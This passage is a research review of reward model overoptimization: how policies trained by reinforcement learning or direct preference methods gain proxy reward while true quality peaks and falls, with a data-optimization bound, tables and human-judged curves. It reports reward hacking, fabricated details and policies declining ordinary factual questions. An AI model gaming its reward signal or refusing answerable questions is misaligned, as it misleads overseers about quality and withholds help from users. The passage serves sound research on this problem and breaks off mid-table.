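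Wang, Du and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They used reinforcement learning to optimize two policies against each of two proxies, one Qwen and one Llama, both 79.8% accurate. At the end, the share of proxy gain that came without gold gain was 0.41 with the Qwen proxy and 0.43 with the Llama proxy for one policy, and 0.61 and 0.66 for the other. The two proxies were about equally exploitable by then, and the choice of policy affected the share more than the choice of proxy did.

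Earlier in training, at 4 nats, they were not. The first policy's shares were 0.14 with the Qwen proxy and −0.14 with the Llama proxy. The negative share means that the gold reward had risen more than the proxy reward. The second policy's shares were 0.45 with the Qwen proxy and 0.17 with the Llama proxy.

The two proxies also failed in different ways. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details when answering at least 97% of questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up law. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The proxies' accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict which failure would occur.

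### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a proxy of 12 million parameters and then one of 3 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and its proxy-gold gap was almost the same size, though a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. It also moved less from its base policy in the same number of training steps.

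Gao and colleagues suggested that optimization reweights the answers the base policy already gives, so a larger policy starts with better answers but doesn't optimize any harder against the reward model. They could not rule out a trend because they tested only two policy sizes, and in a forum post they called the result "very preliminary evidence". Even so, it was the only result on policy size under a separate reward model in the table of scale trends in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026).

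Raychev and colleagues have since tried four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a 4-billion judge. When the judge gave direct verdicts, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When it reasoned first, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion policy at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at about step 460. Larger policies may have exploited the judge's errors sooner, or each step may simply have moved the largest policy further. The 2022 comparison measured distance in KL rather than steps, so the two results are compatible, and neither settles whether larger policies exploit a judge's errors sooner.

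### A law joining data and optimization

The 2022 study did not produce a rule for how far to optimize with a given number of comparisons, because α and β varied less cleanly with data than with reward model size. Aouad and colleagues derived such a rule in 2026 by adding preference data to the simplified setting they had used for their limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which assumes that answers' true values are normally distributed.

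The model has a large pool of possible answers, whose values are independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the values or the prompt. The policy then receives the labels and the prompt and picks a relevant answer, while staying within K nats, on average, of the base policy. The parameter p represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every comparison helps with every prompt.

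Aouad and colleagues prove that the policy's average gain over the base policy satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

so whichever is smaller, the divergence budget K or the data term, sets the limit. The proof treats the two limits separately.

For the divergence budget, they use a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under that second distribution. Take the optimized policy as the first, the base policy as the second, and f as t times the answer's value above μ, where t is any positive number. The base policy ignores value, so its answers have normally distributed values, and the average of $e^f$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing through by t gives

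$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

M preference comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, whose expected value remains μ, so the policy can gain only by choosing an answer that annotators compared. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. Under the generous assumption that the labels reveal the compared answers' exact values, the policy would choose the best relevant one, or an uncompared answer if all the compared ones were below average.

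Call the resulting gain Z. Since Z is either zero or the excess value of one particular answer, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t \times \text{excess}}$ over all the relevant compared answers. The average of that sum is at most $2pM e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Because the exponential function curves upward, $e$ raised to the average of tZ can't exceed the average of $e^{tZ}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

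$$\text{average of } Z \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the previous expression with ln(1+2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

The result implies that a developer with M comparisons can use about ln(pM) nats of optimization, and that further optimization cannot raise the ceiling. Each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n sampling, the KL is close to ln n − 1 for large n, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

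That rule may be too generous. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly reachable by considering annotators who compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which ranks the whole set. The gain they can guarantee this way has the same form, but its data term is $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$. The square root halves the logarithm of M, so the true optimal n could grow only with the square root of M. Random labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula give the same form when there are enough of them.

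With p = 1, the data term is 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Using 300 times the data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only about a third, from 3.9σ to 5.2σ. The ceiling reaches 5.2σ only if K is at least 13.3 nats, which would take about 1.6 million answers per prompt with best-of-n sampling.

The theorem limits how high the gold reward can go but does not imply that it will fall. In the construction that nearly reaches this limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the labels. The average gold reward then equals the average proxy reward for any policy, so optimizing the proxy never lowers the average gold reward. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than this ideal one, as every trained network presumably does.

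### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that real users had given to chatbots, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. By adding prompts, they raised the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. They applied best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward for each amount of data.

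They also tried exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each sampled answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's proxy reward. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. It requires no training because it only reweights answers the base policy has already written.

The researchers fitted the peak gold reward with several formulas, each with a free intercept and slope, and calculated R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. For the smallest proxy with deterministic labels and best-of-n sampling, R² was 0.992 for $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for M itself. Quality clearly does not grow in proportion to the data, or anywhere near it. The plain logarithm was a much closer rival:

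| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √(ln M) | R² for ln M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Deterministic | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | Random | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion | Random | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion | Deterministic | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, statistical tests could not separate the two formulas in any of the four combinations of labels and method. They favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with deterministic labels. The formulas are hard to separate because ln M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. If the two formulas agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

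Because the intercept and slope are free, the experiment tests the shape of the law but not its constants, which look doubtful. Best-of-8,192 sampling reaches only about 8.0 nats, so if p were 1, the divergence budget would become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not help. Yet the peak gold reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, and data could still be the limit there only if p were below about 0.005. The theory treats reward modelling as choosing among answers that annotators have already compared. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalize to answers nobody had compared, and a single number p can hardly describe how well a network does that.

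The gold scores were not normally distributed either, at least on the four prompts the researchers examined. They did not train a policy or ask people to judge the answers, and they list both as future work.

Even with these objections, improvement from more preference data is slow. On the fitted square-root curve, going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons brings about 13% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000, while going from 150,000 to 300,000 brings about 10%.

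More preference data helps slowly because optimizers find answers that are rare in the data. Best-of-n sampling finds answers that the base policy gives about once in n tries, while M comparisons between ordinary answers will rarely include anything much rarer than one in M. If an optimizer reaches answers ten times rarer, annotators need ten times as many comparisons to cover them. This is equally true of ordinary errors and bizarre exploits, so slow returns to data don't favour either reading of the fall. The larger 2022 proxies peaked later and higher, as the ordinary-error reading predicts. This favours that reading somewhat, although the proxies' resemblance to the gold model weakens the evidence.

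Reinforcement learning goes far beyond what any dataset of ordinary answers could cover. The policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained ended 112 to 261 nats from their base policies, while the proxies had learned from at most 20,000 comparisons, enough by the law for no more than 10.6 nats. Much of that distance was probably drift unrelated to the reward. The extra optimization was wasted but did little damage in these runs, which used a KL penalty. The gold reward mostly levelled off and ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

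## Does the same decline appear without a separate reward model?

In the experiments described so far, researchers optimized a policy against a separate reward model or a judge that served as one. Direct preference methods instead train the policy on the preference comparisons themselves, and the policy generates no answers to be scored during training. In most experiments with these methods, quality still rises, peaks and falls. This matters for the adversarial reading, which depends on a search for the reward model's mistakes.

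### How a policy can contain a reward model

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective from reinforcement learning has an exact solution in terms of the base policy $\pi_0$ and the penalty coefficient λ:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, substitute π* into the definition of KL and rearrange:

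$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.5 and 99.995% at λ = 0.1.

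Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda \ln Z$$

Any policy is thus the best policy for some implicit reward, which equals λ ln(π/π₀) up to a constant. This reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The constant, λ ln Z, can't be computed for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards.

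For a comparison in which the annotator preferred answer w to answer l, the difference in implicit reward is the margin

$$\Delta = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]$$

Training then takes one step instead of two, adjusting the policy's weights to reduce the average penalty g(Δ) over all comparisons. The three best-known direct methods use different penalties. They are direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

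| Method | Penalty g(Δ) | At Δ = 0 | At Δ = 1 | At Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + e^−Δ) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO uses the same penalty that trains an ordinary reward model. This penalty keeps shrinking as the margin widens, so if annotators always prefer one answer to another, DPO pushes the loser's probability towards zero however large λ is. SLiC's penalty is zero once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's grows again beyond that point. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO partly because of this weakness in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that they thought removing the reward model also removes a source of restraint, and that DPO could end with a policy that always gives the same answer.

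λ (which papers on these methods usually write as β) controls how far the policy has to move. A margin of 1 requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 7 at λ = 0.5 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore gives the policy a loose KL budget.

### The 2024 curves

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported a slight drop in quality late in one experiment and raised the possibility that this was overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gave the first systematic answer a year later. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 comparisons between summaries. They tried seven values of λ for each method and model size, 63 combinations in all.

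GPT-4 compared the policy's summary of each post with the dataset's own summary and picked the better one. The share of comparisons the policy won, on 256 posts held back from training, replaced the gold reward as the measure of quality.

With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL from the base policy increased. Policies with a loose KL budget ended training further from the base policy than those with a moderate budget, and were often worse. Quality also fell within single runs. At 6.9 billion parameters, most policies with a loose budget did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse while their KL kept growing. Memorization can't explain a decline that early, because the policy had not yet seen any comparison twice.

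More comparisons raised the peak for separate reward models. But in a direct method, each batch of comparisons both adds information and changes the policy, so training on more data also means optimizing harder.

Quality declined least with IPO, which also stayed closer to the base policy at the same λ, as its proposers would have predicted. With 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter models did worst, moving furthest for a given λ, and their quality began to fall almost immediately. In the 2022 experiments, the point where quality peaked depended on the size of the reward model but barely on the size of the policy. A direct method uses one network as both policy and reward model, so the early failure of the smallest models is consistent with those results.

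The individual points on these curves are noisy because Rafailov and colleagues trained each combination only once, and a win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evidence for the hump is that it recurred across methods and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced it with a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

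### Later experiments

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a design closer to the 2022 one. A single fixed reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so both steps used the same measure of quality. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries, three times per setting. At λ = 0.01, DPO's score peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The decline therefore doesn't require a mismatch between the annotators and the judge.

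In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four larger models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They compared each policy with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to general instructions. For every model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Memorization may have contributed to the drop, since the policies saw the same comparisons repeatedly.

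The largest set of runs complicates the link between λ and decline. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied λ and the learning rate together for Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, DPO gained 176 Elo points over the starting policy, but the worst settings ended below it, 295 points behind the best. Loose budgets had done badly in the 2024 experiments, yet the best overall setting on their main dataset used the loosest budget they tried, λ = 0.01, at every model size. A small λ allows the policy to move far from its starting point, but the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it does move. The best settings also changed with the preference data, and for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst of the nine they compared on another.

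All these studies used a model as the judge, and different judges can give different results for the same policy. Nguyen and colleagues tested length-corrected DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. A reward model preferred its answers to the dataset's 84% of the time, compared with 82% for plain DPO, but GPT-4 preferred them 58% of the time, compared with 71% for plain DPO. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine settings with two judges from different developers. The rankings agreed closely for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98) but not for the smallest model (−0.27).

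### What a developer can watch instead of a proxy reward

A developer who uses a direct method has no proxy reward to monitor, so the obvious substitutes are training statistics. One is how often the implicit reward ranks held-out comparisons correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO seemed to show a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

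Training loss was no better a guide, and neither was loss on held-out data. Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a worse version of the policy. Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest validation loss at each of their five model sizes. On tests of chat quality, these settings were on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst, and the one chosen at 0.6 billion parameters was the worst.

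A third statistic is the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. Training usually lowers it, even though training is supposed to make good answers more likely. Some of this drop is unavoidable because developers generally fine-tune the base policy on the preferred answers first. Those answers are then typical of the base policy, so moving away from it in any direction lowers their average log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as this log-probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen a long way.

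Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A reward model judged their answers to 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots. The best policies made the preferred answers moderately likely, and maximizing the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers often hurt quality. A quadratic fitted the relation between log-probability and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line. Other abilities did not all decline at the same rate as open-ended quality, and policies that kept the preferred answers likelier recalled facts better on two trivia tests.

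Shi and colleagues did find a more promising warning sign. They looked at the ten most likely next words or word fragments (tokens) at each point in an answer and measured how evenly the policy spread its probability among them. With DPO and IPO, the spread first became more even and then less so, often reversing at about the time quality peaked. With SLiC the trend never reversed, and the sign was instead a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, meaning the policy was choosing unlikely words more often. The researchers identified both signs by looking back over finished runs, so the signs still need to be tested as a stopping rule.

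### Length

Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and policies trained with DPO tend to write increasingly long ones, so length may help explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a policy's implicit reward they could predict from answer length alone. The share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it was also higher for policies with tight KL budgets. They suggested that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones.

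Length is probably not the main cause of the fall, though. Models relied on length most under tight budgets, where there was least overoptimization. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the shape of the curve for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but did not remove the decline and may have worsened it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a length correction did not prevent the fall at λ = 0.01.

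Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation, at either model size, between the length of a policy's answers and the probability it gave to preferred answers. That probability is a different quantity from the implicit reward of the policy's own answers, so the finding doesn't contradict the 2024 result.

### Why the loss permits bad policies

Rafailov and colleagues argue that, for a given set of comparisons, a direct method's loss has many equally good solutions, some of which put most of their probability on answers nobody has judged. Their simplest case has one prompt and three possible answers. Annotators compared only the first two, choosing the first once and the second once.

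Suppose that the base policy gives the first two answers equally often. The contradictory labels pull the margin in opposite directions, so the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is zero, meaning that the trained policy also gives these two answers equally often. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore minimize the loss. In the limit, so does (0, 0, 1), which always gives the third answer, even though the labels contain no information about that answer. SLiC constrains the policy even less, since any margin between −1 and 1 gives the same total penalty.

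The labels don't have to conflict. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use a base policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a single label saying that B is better than A. The table shows three policies that a direct method could reach from there:

| Policy | A | B | C | B's probability divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
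| Base policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| First | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Third | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.99 | 3 |

The margin depends only on the last column, so DPO, IPO and SLiC each give all three policies the same loss. Only the first policy is a sensible response to the label. The second policy has halved the probability of the answer the annotator preferred.

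The same holds in general. If the log-probability of every compared answer to a prompt falls by the same amount, the margins between them don't change, and the policy can give the lost probability to answers outside the data. Such answers always exist, because no realistic dataset covers more than a tiny part of the possible answers.

Reinforcement learning has a safeguard that these losses lack, a KL penalty on the answers that the current policy writes. If the base policy gave the three answers in the first example equally often, moving to (0, 0, 1) would produce a KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The penalty would be λ times that, so the move would improve the objective only if the reward model scored the third answer high enough to outweigh it.

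Nguyen and colleagues explain how a direct method becomes less effective at keeping the policy close to the base policy. When margins are small, any smooth penalty is roughly a term that rewards wider margins plus a term that penalizes their square. If the compared answers come from the current policy, the squared term pulls the policy back towards the base policy just as a KL penalty would. But the dataset is fixed, so once the policy has moved away from the one that generated it, the squared term also lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. This effect grows as the policy moves further.

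They tested this by weighting each comparison by how likely its two answers are under the current policy, relative to the base policy. With this weighting, DPO at λ = 0.01 levelled off at a d of about 5.5, or a KL of 30 nats, and did not decline over two passes. This supports their account only moderately. The weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data, which slows training almost to a stop, so ordinary early stopping might have worked equally well.

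A loss that permits a bad policy doesn't necessarily lead to one, since training starts at the base policy and may settle on a sensible solution nearby. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a toy problem small enough to track every possible answer. A small network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which makes 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three. With all three methods, and with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability ended up on a few sequences that were in neither training set, and the probability of the two compared sequences could fall a great deal. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if many solutions are equally good.

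Language models move probability in a similar way, although nobody can track the probability of every possible answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that when a small Pythia model was trained with DPO, preferred and rejected answers could both become less likely while probability concentrated on other outputs. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the worst-affected token in an answer typically fell by about 10, making it roughly 22,000 times less likely. A few tokens can therefore cause most of the drop in an answer's probability, which may be why policies can improve while the dataset's preferred answers become much less likely.

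Gaps in the data do not fully explain the decline. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues that compared ordinary direct methods with versions in which the policy keeps writing new answers for comparison. Both overoptimized. The ordinary methods declined more, but differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap.

Better losses would not remove the limit set by finite data either. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 also covers direct methods, because the proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons. For 92,000 comparisons, the data term is at most about 12 nats, so optimizing beyond that cannot raise the ceiling on quality.

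### What this implies for the adversarial reading

The 2024 curves look like the 2022 ones, but researchers can't plot the gap between proxy and gold reward in the same way, because the only proxy is the implicit reward λ ln(π/π₀). The average of this reward over the policy's own answers is λ times the KL divergence by definition, so plotting it against KL would give a straight line whatever happened to quality. The implicit reward also changes with every update, whereas a separate reward model stays fixed while the policy optimizes against it.

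The lack of a fixed scorer matters because finding adversarial examples takes a search. Best-of-n sampling and PPO both search for answers that the reward model scores highly, so they can find and exploit its bizarre mistakes. A direct method samples no answers from the policy during training. An unjudged answer can become more likely because of how the network generalizes from the comparisons, but no step checks whether a scorer overrates it.

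A hump is therefore weak evidence of adversarial exploitation, since training without any such search produces one too. But the falls in the 2022 experiments were not necessarily ordinary error. A reward model scores every answer the policy writes, so the unconstrained drift described above can't be the full explanation there, and the two kinds of training could produce similar curves for different reasons. To distinguish exploitation from ordinary error, researchers need evidence beyond the shape of the curve, such as the content of the answers or the effect of a stronger search.

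There is one argument that direct methods search implicitly. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a separate decision whose value depends on what could follow it. The value of a partial answer then includes a soft maximum over every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in the data at that point. When λ is small, the soft maximum is close to the single highest value, so one badly overestimated token can dominate. This would help explain why loose budgets do worse. But their experiments don't separately test this reinterpretation of the mathematics, and the mistakes it describes are overestimates that arise wherever data are missing. An adversarial example also requires a process that searches for the worst overestimates.

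## Do the curves hold with human judges, other tasks and recent models?

The 2022 experiment used a gold reward model in place of people, and most later experiments also use a model as the judge. Their curves reflect human judgments of the answers only to the extent that these models agree with people.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the gold model and the proxies share mistakes, and that the labels differ from what people want. Both weaknesses probably make the measured fall milder than the one people would see.

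*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI study, gives some idea of how similar the mistakes of different reward models are. The researchers trained reward models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the same human comparisons of summaries. On pairs of summaries from one policy, the two models agreed with each other 79% of the time, but they agreed with the majority of a group of labelers only 71% and 72.5% of the time, respectively. Both models were also biased towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the models preferred it only 64% and 66% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, people and models preferred it at about the same rate.

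Such a shared bias can make an experiment underestimate the gap between proxy reward and real quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: real quality with a variance of 1, a mistake that the gold model also makes with a variance of 0.5, and a mistake of the proxy's own with a variance of 0.5. Selecting answers by proxy reward raises each part in proportion to its variance. When the proxy reward rises by 2, real quality rises by 1 and each mistake by 0.5. The gold reward includes the shared mistake, so it rises by 1.5. The measured gap between proxy and gold reward is then 0.5, but the gap between proxy reward and real quality is 1.

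The difference between what people label as better and what they want is harder to deal with, because it also affects experiments with human judges. If annotators favour answers that merely look right, the same mistake enters both the labels and the final scores, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

One bias could work in the other direction. The gold model was trained on fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for heavily optimized ones are also extrapolations. If it gives good answers low scores because they are unusual, the gold reward will fall where people would see no decline in quality. Researchers need human ratings to check whether the fall is real.

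### Curves judged by people

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier work on overoptimization used synthetic judges, partly because people are too slow to score outputs during training. The two human-judged curves described here date from 2020 and 2023 and used policies far weaker than current models.

In the 2020 study, the researchers used PPO to train a series of policies against a single reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 human comparisons. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the base policy and others moved far from it. Hired labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those the original posters had written.

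Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries more. With further optimization, their preferences fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. Summaries from a policy about 250 nats from the base policy were long and oddly worded, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

The labelers also judged summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048 (6.6 nats). The researchers repeated the procedure with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models, then fell much faster. Optimizing a poor proxy can therefore lower quality even when the proxy is not a neural network.

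Human judgments become less informative as a policy improves. Two labelers agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter base policy, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the optimized version. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell from 70% to 62%. Because labelers agreed with the reward model about as often as they agreed with each other, this drop doesn't by itself show that the reward model was breaking down.

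In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) produced the other human-judged curve, for general instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions and paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of its answers to another 10,000. They trained a reward model on these labels and optimized against it with PPO and best-of-n sampling, among other methods. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 805 instructions.

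The base policy won 44% of these comparisons. PPO raised the win rate to 55% at its best, and best-of-n sampling raised it to 51%. The paper gives the n for the 51% result as 16 in one place and 1,024 in another. With more optimization, the reward model's score kept rising but the win rate fell. PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps. The best n was around 16, which gives a policy only 1.8 nats from the base policy.

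Judging one policy on the 805 instructions cost $242 and gave a standard error of almost 2 percentage points. A curve with 20 points would cost nearly $5,000 and still be too noisy to show a small decline between neighbouring points.

The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, which probably affected the shape of the PPO curve. The PPO policy's answers grew from an average of 278 characters to 683 at step 40, then shrank to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200, so part of the falling win rate may reflect shorter answers. Length can't explain the decline in best-of-n sampling, because the selected answers kept getting longer after n = 16.

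Crowdworkers' approval also did not guarantee accuracy. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO policy trained on human labels wrote a confident paragraph that misidentified Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues said it was unclear whether optimization had improved the policies' knowledge or faithfulness to facts. Accuracy could therefore start to fall well before approval does.

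### Why inconsistent labels matter

Dubois and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the crowdworkers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as a fourth person did (66%).

When GPT-4 did both the labelling and the judging, however, win rates did not rise and then fall. The win rate of best-of-n sampling kept rising up to n = 1,024, where it looked much better than PPO, whereas the crowdworkers had found the opposite. GPT-4's good agreement with human judges on single comparisons therefore did not guarantee that it would reproduce their curve.

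GPT-4's labels were too consistent to produce the hump. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for the GPT-4 prompt. The hump appeared when the researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random, but not when they flipped 17.5% or used a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators without flips.

Randomly flipping labels has much the same effect as having less data. If people would prefer one answer 70% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that to 60%, which halves the answer's lead over an even split. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so a reward model would need at least four times as many noisy labels to learn the same preference. The 10,000 noisy comparisons were equivalent to no more than about 2,500 clean ones.

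This gives some support to the view that ordinary error explains the fall, because random flips make a reward model less accurate in general without pushing it towards any particular bizarre answer. The support is limited because a less accurate network may also have more blind spots for an optimizer to find.

The result also suggests that the 2022 curves, which used perfectly consistent labels, show less overoptimization than human labels would have produced with the same amount of data. The gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments even without label noise, but noise seems to make it peak earlier.

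The noisy simulator was better for comparing methods, as its ranking of them had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking, but it trained worse policies. In crowdworkers' judgments, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly fewer than the base policy, while PPO trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels won 50%.

### Newer language models

Newer language models still overoptimize when a model is the judge, as in the 2026 experiments of Raychev and colleagues and of Barla and colleagues. *RePO* (2025) tested another direct method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and measured quality by GPT-4 win rates. A formula like those of 2022 fitted the win rates well, but it used the average margin between preferred and rejected answers during training instead of the KL. The fit therefore doesn't confirm the 2022 relationship with distance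 from the base policy.

Other text tasks have also given similar results. Gao and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser.

Two studies from 2026 avoid the risk that a model judge shares the reward model's errors. One measured whether answers to legal questions were correct, and the other measured whether a robot had opened the right drawer.

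### Legal questions

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The proxy was a hand-written formula rather than a learned reward model. It added up an answer's citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

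| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

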